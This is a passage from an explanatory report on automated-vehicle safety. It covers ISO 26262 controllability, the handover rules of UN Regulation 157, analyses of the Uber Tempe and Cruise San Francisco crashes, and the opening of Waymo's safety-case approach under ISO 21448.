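Makers could also count the same backup twice. Under ISO 26262, developers may split a requirement between two redundant parts and give each a lower ASIL if the parts are sufficiently independent. Two level B parts can together meet a level D requirement, and two level A parts can meet a level B requirement. Suppose a maker rates a steering failure C1 because the automation can brake as a backup, which lowers the steering from D to B. The maker could then split the B requirement between the steering and the same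 backup braking, leaving each at level A.

Redefining controllability could still help with parts such as headlights, if the automation can manage without them. But before claiming credit for this, the maker would have to prove independence and assure the correcting function to a level that justifies the credit. Some of the cost that Shah and Ibarra want to save would then move from the component to the automation.

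### Modelling who does what

Monkhouse and colleagues begin earlier in the process, with how engineers find hazards. The older British model shows a driver controlling a vehicle. Their enhanced version divides control into three levels, which either a human or a machine can carry out:

- Strategy, such as choosing a route.
- Manoeuvring, such as getting through a junction.
- Basic control, such as steering and braking from moment to moment.

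The model also includes what the human and the machine each perceive and what each expects to happen next. An analyst can use it to look for points where the two understand the situation differently.

Monkhouse and colleagues tried the model on three driver-assistance features. For each driving task, they asked who does it, who monitors it and who could notice danger and act. With adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, the machine follows other vehicles but cannot fully monitor that task. If a car cuts in from the next lane, the machine may not brake until that car is well into the machine's lane. An attentive driver would usually see the manoeuvre coming and react earlier.

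Adding lane centring revealed that the list of driving tasks omitted deciding when to use the automation. For instance, a driver who does not know that packed snow is blocking the radar may leave the system on when it can no longer follow traffic safely. Traffic jam assist, which steers, accelerates and brakes in slow queues, affected eight of 26 groups of driving tasks and suggested that monitoring the automation was also missing from the list.

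The other two proposals, rating everything C3 and giving the automation credit, only change the score of a hazard that engineers have already identified. The enhanced model may help them find hazards that arise because a human and a machine share the driving. But it produces no C value, so a supplier cannot use it to determine whether a steering motor needs ASIL B or D. It is also less useful for a car with no driver, because control is no longer shared.

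Monkhouse and colleagues acknowledged that analysts would need a method for using the model. Monkhouse developed one in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (2022), along with a pattern for the safety case. She tested both on several features and, with engineers from the automated-driving company Oxbotica, on a highly automated vehicle. She describes the result as a proof of concept that still needs testing in ordinary product development.

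### Reusing a component with its old rating

Shah and Ibarra worry that components will face overly strict requirements. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warns of the opposite mistake. A company may buy an ordinary car, add a computer that drives it, and rely on the car's existing safety ratings, although some of them assume a human driver. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, point out that the automation then becomes responsible for every correction the driver was expected to make under those ratings. The company may not know what those corrections are, because it may not have access to the carmaker's analysis.

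They list corrections that they have noted or had to make themselves:

- pressing hard on the brake pedal after the power assistance fails
- controlling the car after a tyre bursts
- pumping the brakes by hand when the anti-lock system stops working after long use on a slippery surface
- finding a path after debris has badly damaged the windscreen
- stopping by whatever natural light there is after the headlights fail at speed

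A driver might manage any of these actions without knowing that a safety rating depended on it. An automated system can do them only if its developers designed it to. It may, for example, have no way to press harder on the brake pedal.

The company should therefore obtain the original controllability assumptions or reconstruct them. For each one, it has to show that the automation can do what the driver was expected to do, or find another argument for safety. If the assumptions are unavailable, Koopman, Kane and Black recommend analysing how each vehicle component could fail and whether the automation could respond safely. They also recommend treating defects reported in comparable production cars as credible failures, since those defects have already occurred. Their examples include uncommanded acceleration, delayed braking and a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's direction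 of travel.

Loss of power steering belongs on the same list, because a driver may still be able to turn the wheel with more effort, but an automated system would need another source of steering force. Quartz (2026) reports that Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars in the United States in 2025 because the steering assistance could fail. Owners had complained of unexpectedly heavy steering or a loss of steering control. Tesla issued a remote software update to deal with voltage irregularities and stress on circuit-board components.

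A component's good service record may hide such problems. ISO 26262 exempts components that are "proven in use" from the full development process if their observed rate of incidents is low enough. For ASIL D, Schildbach gives the limit as one incident in a billion hours. But if drivers corrected some failures and never reported them, the record makes the component look more reliable than it would be in a driverless car.

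### Where the standards stand

ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. Under the 2018 edition, controllability still depends on what the people involved can do. In 2025, Shah and Ibarra wrote that the standards did not yet cover driving automation.

ISO 19725, *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems — System safety guidelines*, published in 2026, covers steering that sends the driver's commands to the wheels electronically. It emphasises redundant control paths and power supplies, which a driverless car would also need. But it applies only to manual driving and excludes automated steering and the misuse of hands-free driving.

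## UN Regulation 157: a car that hands control back to the driver

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, was the first international regulation for approving cars that drive themselves. It covers the case between a car with an attentive driver and a car with no driver. The car drives itself on a motorway while the person behind the wheel watches a film, but that person must take over when the car signals them to.

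### Who watches the road and who takes over

SAE International's standard J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ mainly in who monitors the road and who is the fallback.

| Level | Who monitors the road | Who is the fallback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, all the time | The driver, at any moment and perhaps without warning | Lane centring with adaptive cruise control |
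| 3 | The car, under set conditions | The driver, after a request from the car | Automated lane keeping under Regulation 157 |
| 4 | The car, under set conditions | The car | A driverless taxi |

Some Level 2 systems steer through city junctions, while the first Level 3 systems worked only in motorway queues, so a higher level does not mean that the car can do more. The level also affects who is responsible for a crash. In China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026), an official explains that the driver is clearly responsible at Levels 1 and 2, but that from Level 3 upwards responsibility can fall on the driver, the carmaker or the system's supplier.

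### Where the car may drive itself

The current version of *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), came into force in January 2023. It allows automated lane keeping only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical separation between the two directions of traffic. The speed limit was originally 60 km/h and is now 130 km/h, but the system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself when it has to stop the car without the driver's help.

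Later amendments have dealt with other matters. The handover times do not appear in any of the summaries of the first four supplements in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), a further supplement goes to a vote in March 2027 and covers how national authorities consult each other before an approval.

### The handover step by step

While the car drives itself, it must keep checking that the driver could take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car starts a transition demand, the formal request to take back control. It also looks for signs that the driver is awake, such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate movements or use of the controls. It must have detected at least two different signs within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver at once, and it starts a transition demand if the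 driver does not react within 15 seconds.

A driver who fell asleep just after the last confirmation could therefore sleep for up to 45 seconds before the demand to take over. The car may classify the driver as unavailable sooner, and it keeps driving in the meantime.

The car must also issue a demand when it detects a failure that affects its ability to comply, or an unplanned event such as roadworks or missing lane markings. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit on the route, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing.

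A transition demand consists of a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. Any film playing on the car's screen stops immediately. Within four seconds the warning must become more intense and include a vibration or something else the driver can feel. The car keeps driving throughout. The driver takes over by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel is also enough if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, which it may do by checking where the driver is looking.

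If the driver does not respond to the demand to take over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which ends in a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand starts, except after a severe failure, when it may begin at once. During the manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It drives to the safest stopping place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder, or stops in its own lane.

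The table shows how far a car would travel if nobody responded, assuming it kept its speed for ten seconds and then braked at 4 m/s². The last column gives the minimum distance ahead at which its sensors must reliably detect an object.

| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Braking distance | Total | Minimum sensing range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 46 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m | 83 m |
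| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 150 m |

At 130 km/h the car covers 150 metres in just over four seconds, so it could reach a stationary lorry at the edge of its sensing range long before the ten seconds are over. The driver cannot be the fallback for such an obstacle. The regulation requires the car to be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which the system may operate, braking harder than 4 m/s² if necessary.

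### How quickly drivers recover

Most people can put their hands on the wheel within ten seconds. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people drive a simulated motorway at 70 mph and asked them to take back control when nothing urgent was happening. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been sitting idle and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

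Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*. The average take-over time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from less than 1 second to nearly 20. People took over faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone.

Understanding the traffic takes longer. For *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road. After each clip, the participants marked the positions of the other cars on a plan of the road and estimated their relative speeds. The positions became no more accurate once clips lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but the speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. The participants only had to watch a screen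 during the clips, so a driver who is also steering might need longer.

Together, these results suggest that many drivers would be steering before they knew how fast the cars around them were moving. But the results come from simulators and a laboratory, where nobody can get hurt and participants expect something to happen.

Two press drives of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, the first system approved under the regulation, do not fill this gap, because neither reviewer measured how a distracted owner responds to an unexpected demand to take over. T3's *This level 3 autonomous driving system can do 59 mph* describes a 2024 drive near Berlin in a faster version that had not yet been approved. The system worked only behind another car travelling at no more than 95 km/h and returned control to the driver when there was no car to follow. auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr* recalls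 a 2023 drive in Los Angeles that went well.

### The competent and careful driver

While the system is active, the car must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Regulators judge what is preventable by imagining what a competent and careful human driver could do. The regulation sets exact rules for a few situations, such as another car cutting in. In other critical situations, the car must reduce the risk at least as well as that driver could.

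An annex to the regulation contains two mathematical models of the driver, which carmakers may use as guidance. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes them as a way to separate scenarios where the automation should avoid an accident from those where it could not be expected to.

In the first model, the driver can only brake. The driver notices a car cutting in once its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk. If the two cars would collide in less than two seconds at their current speeds, the driver sees a danger and starts braking 0.75 seconds later. Braking reaches its full strength of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², after another 0.6 seconds.

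The driver in the second model anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to it, after a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. Comfortable braking is 4 m/s² and the maximum is 6 m/s².

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when another car moves into its lane at 40 km/h, drifting sideways at 1 metre per second. The gap between them is 9 metres when the other car passes the 0.375-metre mark. The automated car is closing at 5.6 metres per second and would hit the other car in 1.6 seconds, so the first model's driver reacts.

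| What the driver does | Time | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the risk | 0.4 s | 2.2 m |
| Moves to the brake | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Builds up to full braking | 0.6 s | 2.9 m |
| Brakes fully until the speeds match | 0.4 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.2 s | 10.0 m |

The driver needs 10 metres and has 9, so under the first model the collision is unavoidable. The cars would collide at a speed difference of about 14 km/h. With a gap of 11 metres, the same driver would avoid the collision.

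The second model produces the opposite result. Its driver can react as soon as the other car starts moving sideways, which is 0.375 seconds earlier, when the gap is still about 11 metres. Even comfortable braking then uses only about 9 metres.

For a cut-in like this one, however, the binding rule applies instead of the models. The car must avoid a collision if, when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, the time to collision exceeds this value:

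relative speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The other car must also keep a steady speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At a relative speed of 5.6 metres per second, the time-to-collision limit is 0.81 seconds. If the tyre reaches that point 0.72 seconds after the 0.375-metre mark, about 5 metres of the gap remain and the time to collision is 0.9 seconds. This is above the limit, so the automated car has to avoid a crash that the first model's driver could not. According to the annex, the automation may be able to prevent some collisions that are unpreventable by human standards.

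The benchmark applies to the automated system, not to the person who takes over from it. In the first model, the driver begins to brake 1.15 seconds after the other car starts to cut in. Only someone already watching the road could react that quickly, and the person in a Level 3 car may be watching a film.

### What makers sold and withdrew

Honda's Legend in Japan was a rare early Level 3 car (Fortune, 2021). Mercedes-Benz met the UN requirements in December 2021 and offered Drive Pilot in Germany from May 2022, first up to 60 km/h and later up to 95 km/h (Auto.cz, *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*). The American version worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, and the subscription cost $2,500 a year (Jacobs, *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*). BMW followed in March 2024 with a €6,000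 option for the 7 Series that worked up to 60 km/h (heise online, *Autonomous Driving*).

Both German makers dropped Level 3 from their updated models in 2026. According to S&P Global (2026), Stellantis had shelved its own programme in 2025. The reasons given were mainly commercial and technical. Few customers wanted a costly feature that they could seldom use, and Mercedes-Benz's old computer was too slow for speeds above 95 km/h. The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence about whether the handover was safe.

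Mercedes-Benz now offers a Level 2 system that also works in cities but again requires the driver to watch the road all the time. CNA's *Mercedes gets German approval for assisted point-to-point driving* reports that German regulators approved it in November 2026. Auto.cz reports that the company is still working on a Level 3 version for 130 km/h, with no date given, whereas Motor1's *Mercedes était 'trop en avance' sur la conduite sans les mains* reports that Mercedes will go straight to Level 4 some time after 2030.

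China is moving the other way under its own rules. In December 2025 it approved two Level 3 cars, one from Changan for up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and one from BAIC for up to 80 km/h in Beijing. The makers' ride-hailing units were to operate them on designated roads at first (Reuters' *China approves first two level-3 autonomous driving cars from state-owned automakers*, 2025). Volkswagen has a permit to test a Level 3 system in Hefei and hopes to deliver cars with it in the second half of 2027 (UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*).

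### What still depends on the driver

Regulation 157 relies on the driver only for a limited time. If the driver never responds, the car waits at least ten seconds and then stops itself. Drive Pilot also calls the emergency services and unlocks the doors, according to AutoZine's *Mercedes-Benz gecertificeerd voor Level 3 autonoom rijden*. But a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard, because the drivers behind it have to notice it in time. That is a good reason to require faster cars to be able to change lanes, although they may still have to stop in their own lane if traffic or a failure prevents a lane change.

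The regulation relies more on the driver after a severe failure. The system may then no longer meet the requirements, and it must only aim for a safe transition back to the driver. Drive Pilot has duplicate steering, brakes and power supplies so that the car can still be controlled after a failure. Without such backups, the failures that most urgently required the driver would also leave the least time to take over.

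The ten seconds also do not protect a driver who responds too soon. Someone who grabs the wheel after three seconds and looks at the road can switch off the automated driving immediately, probably before understanding the traffic. Bainbridge described the same problem among plant operators. The car may suppress steering that would cause an imminent collision, and automatic emergency braking stays on after the handover. These safeguards can counter a sudden mistake, but a driver who misjudges the speed of a car in the next lane may get no help until a crash is close.

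A driver who takes back control may have very little time to avoid a crash. Reuters reports that in March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 crashed in China seconds after its driver took control from the assisted-driving system, killing three people. That driver was supposed to be watching the road, and a Level 3 driver, who doesn't have to, may be less prepared to take over.

Regulation 157 requires carmakers to allow "sufficient time" for a safe transition and to show that the car can tell whether the driver is available and attentive. But a driver can be awake and looking at the road without yet being able to drive safely. The FAA's conditions for crediting an airline pilot's action also cover whether the crew is likely to succeed.

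## Two crashes: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

A car approved under Regulation 157 normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over. The test cars that Uber ran in Arizona in 2018 also relied on a driver, but gave the driver no useful warning in a sudden emergency. On 18 March 2018, one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while pulling over. She suffered severe injuries.

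The fullest account of the Tempe crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). For the San Francisco crash, Cruise (2024) released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultants Exponent. Cruise hired both firms, and the published version of Exponent's analysis omits much of the detail. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses the two reports to examine safety-engineering questions outside their scope, and advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

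### Tempe, second by second

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own automated driving system. On the night of the crash, the car was on its second lap of a test route, with one test driver and no passengers. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes when its radar first detected Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead on a street-lit road with no crosswalk nearby.

The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg was moving steadily towards the car's lane.

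| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
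| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the car withholds emergency braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The test driver turns the wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the alarm only because it was approaching a planned right turn. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

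### A second without braking

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the test driver took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car did not alert the driver when the delay began.

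If the hazard was still there after the second had passed, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. If it would not, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though hard braking could still have made the impact less severe.

When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Immediate braking within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph, because the braking force would have built up slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph. Both estimates come from a simple calculation that ignores any lag in the brakes.

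Volvo had equipped the car with City Safety, which warns the driver of pedestrians and cyclists ahead and brakes if the driver does not react. But City Safety switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road with City Safety active and no reaction from the driver. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. But City Safety would have started braking only 1.4 seconds before the original impact, when Uber's system still had a plan to steer around her.

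### The test driver as a safety measure

Uber told its test drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. They were to watch the road and take over if a collision was imminent, but not merely because the software had misclassified something.

Uber knew that its drivers would encounter people crossing outside crosswalks, and it used motorised dummies to train drivers to watch for them. Drivers told the NTSB that they met such pedestrians routinely. Uber had therefore trained its drivers for a common hazard that its software was not designed to recognise. If the software detected the danger late, Uber relied on the driver again during the one second in which the software did not brake.

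In aviation terms, Uber was taking credit for operator action, but its car did not give the driver the timely warning that the FAA's conditions require. In Tempe, the only alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, so the driver had to notice the danger without the car's help.

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She last looked down six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. In a later night-time test, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

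The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also listed contributing causes, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. The driver had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times, so Bainbridge would have expected the driver's attention to lapse.

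Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, who used a simpler tablet. This let Uber run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, including Cruise, used two people. The second person was officially there to take notes, but could also have noticed a pedestrian or told the driver to put the phone away.

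Uber also had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules in the 11 months to February 2018. Uber therefore had evidence that some drivers were not watching the road, yet it still relied on its drivers as the main protection in an emergency.

### San Francisco, with nobody in the car

By 2023 Cruise was running taxis in San Francisco without safety drivers. Contractors at a remote assistance centre in Arizona could connect to a car, but they did not supervise each one continuously.

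At 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. The Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane, because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's traffic law, which requires drivers to slow down when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The woman left the Cruise car's lane but stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

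| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Speed of the Cruise car (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | 18.6 | Its front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | – | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | It starts moving again to pull over |
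| Within 5 | Up to 7.7 | Remote assistance staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | – | The software detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops, having dragged her about 20 feet |

A human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Exponent estimates that people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and the Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise car could have avoided her if it had started braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed in its lane.

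To start braking by then, the Cruise car would have had to react instantly when she landed, or react earlier, when the Nissan hit her. Its software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider the possible consequences of one. Exponent says the Cruise car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's figure of 0.78 seconds, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that deadline.

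### How the software misclassified the impact

Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision partly based on the location of the impact. After a frontal impact with a person, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop. In the 2023 crash, the software rated the side impact as less severe and made the car pull over instead.

The software located the impact using tracking data from just before it. But the woman was so close to the bumper that the car's body hid all of her from its lidar sensors except her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

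The car was already in the outermost lane, so even the milder response did not require it to move. But its map mislabelled the lane's edge, and the software did not treat the position as a suitable place to stop.

A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout the dragging. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because her body interfered with the rotation of its wheels, not because the software had recognised a person. Without that interference, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

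Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. ISO 26262 covers only dangers caused by malfunctions, so an analysis under it could have missed this one, which falls under ISO 21448.

### When pulling over causes harm

The Cruise car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle must reach when it cannot continue its trip. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this state does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. SAE does not present J3016, which defines the term, as a safety standard.

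Cruise had good reasons to move its cars out of traffic. Other vehicles may run into a stationary car, and Smart Cities Dive reports complaints about Cruise cars that got stranded or got in the way of emergency vehicles. Koopman suggests such criticism may have influenced the design.

A car can pull over safely only if nobody is in its path or underneath it. If a sensor fails during an ordinary trip, there is usually no reason to suspect that someone is under the car. After a collision, someone could be there, and the sensors may have lost track of them just when the software needs their location.

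Cruise ranked its cars' own malfunctions by how well the car could still drive. A car with a moderate fault would pull over, while one that had lost all its main automated driving functions would stop in its lane. This is a sensible way to rank faults, but it doesn't account for a person underneath a car that is working perfectly. The San Francisco car made its final stop only after the woman's body had caused it to register a fault.

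Moving too soon after a collision can do far more harm than waiting too long. A car that waits unnecessarily may block a lane for a few minutes and risk being hit from behind, though hazard lights can reduce that risk. If it moves with someone underneath, it may kill them. Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, and that it wait briefly for remote assistance. In San Francisco, remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second.

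### What a person in the car would have noticed

Uber relied on a person to watch continuously for a rare emergency, which people do badly. Cruise removed the person without reliably replacing a check that people make almost automatically. Most drivers who see someone in front of the car and then feel a bump will stop and look underneath. Exponent agrees that an alert driver would "not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

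Braking after a collision does not require sustained attention, because the impact alerts the driver. Even Uber's distracted test driver braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg. The Cruise car started moving again 1.83 seconds after its impact, so a person with access to the brake might well have had time to keep it still.

Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early and, convincingly, that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging. He suggests that a safety driver might also have prevented the first impact by slowing down when the woman stopped in the next lane. That would have required the driver to be watching, and the Tempe crash shows that a company cannot assume a safety driver will be.

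Checking under the car and calling an ambulance are easy to leave off a list of driving functions. In San Francisco, a bystander called the ambulance, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors contacted the emergency services.

### What the companies and regulators changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash, and Arizona's governor had its testing privileges suspended a week later. In December 2018 the company resumed on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. According to the NTSB, it had made several changes:

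- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- Uber removed the one-second delay, and the car now braked hard even if it could only reduce the severity of a crash.
- City Safety stayed on. Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to settle which system's braking commands took priority.
- Each car again carried two people, and Uber monitored their attention in real time.

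In Uber's simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. This is limited evidence because Uber already knew which crash it had to prevent. The change to City Safety is stronger evidence, because Uber and Volvo had considered it and Uber's software incompatible but solved the problem within nine months.

The NTSB asked the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to require safety self-assessments from companies testing automated cars and to evaluate them. The NTSB also asked Arizona to approve tests only after experts had reviewed the company's plan, including how the company would deal with inattentive drivers. It criticised the state for not setting up such a process in the 20 months since the crash.

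By the time of the San Francisco crash, companies had to report such crashes to NHTSA. Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day reports. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company met officials the morning after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise tried to show regulators the full video without pointing out the dragging, and that poor internet connections probably kept some of them from seeing the video properly. It did not find that Cruise intended to mislead them.

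California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software so that the cars would remain stopped after a similar collision. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

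### Were these situations too rare to specify?

Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called the San Francisco scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The chief executive called it an "edge case". Developers can hardly write requirements for such events if they are too unusual to foresee.

This does not excuse Uber's design, because people often cross roads away from crosswalks. A count near the Tempe crash site recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in one day, although a nearby concert probably raised the numbers.

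The San Francisco sequence was much rarer. Cruise said it was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. But if the 950 recalled cars had each driven a hypothetical 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have covered five million miles about every five and a half weeks. One injury is too few to establish a rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one injury per 200 million miles to one per 900,000, or from one every four years to one a week for that fleet.

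Developers could require the car to stay still after hitting anything that might be a person, until someone has established where that person is. This would cover a pedestrian thrown by another car, a cyclist who falls and a child who runs out from behind a van, without developers having to foresee every way a person could end up under a car. Cruise already had part of such a rule, because its software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian after a collision. However, the software could still allow the car to move if it classified the impact as being on the side.

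The claim is more convincing for the seconds before the impact. A car could slow down whenever it detects a collision in the next lane, but a person might also stumble off a kerb or step out from behind a bus. Developers have to decide how much risk justifies braking, and a car that brakes too readily may cause rear-end collisions. Koopman accepts that developers cannot predict every event, but says they should not exclude a scenario from the safety analysis just because it seems unreasonable to them.

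## Waymo: a safety case for driverless taxis

The Cruise crash showed that a driverless car can injure someone even when none of its parts has failed, so a company that runs such cars has to show more than the reliability of their parts. Waymo tries to do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and is now a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. It carries passengers without a driver in cities including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. It has published its method and much of its crash data, but not the safety case itself.

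### Harm without a malfunction

A maker could develop every component of a driverless car to ASIL D, the strictest level in ISO 26262, and the car might still hit a pedestrian it did not recognise. The companion standard ISO 21448 points out that ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" (ISO, 2022).

ISO 21448 examines that assumption. A hazard of this type requires both a weakness in the design, called a functional insufficiency, and a situation that exposes it, called a triggering condition. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes, even though no part has broken.

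The weakness can be a gap in the specification, such as Uber's failure to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, or a performance limit, such as the Cruise software's error in locating the impact.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
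|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Tests confirm that the car copes | No harm results, though testing may reveal them |
| **Hazardous** | Developers change the design or restrict its use, then test again | Developers search for them, so that they become known |

Developers can address a known hazardous scenario by improving the system, restricting where it operates, guarding against foreseeable misuse or handing control to a person. A driverless taxi cannot hand control to a person in an emergency, so if it handles fog badly, Waymo has to improve its sensors or software, or keep the taxi out of fog.

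Developers then compare the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre, which they might derive from traffic statistics. They also set a validation target, such as a number of test hours without hazardous behaviour, to show that the car meets the criterion.

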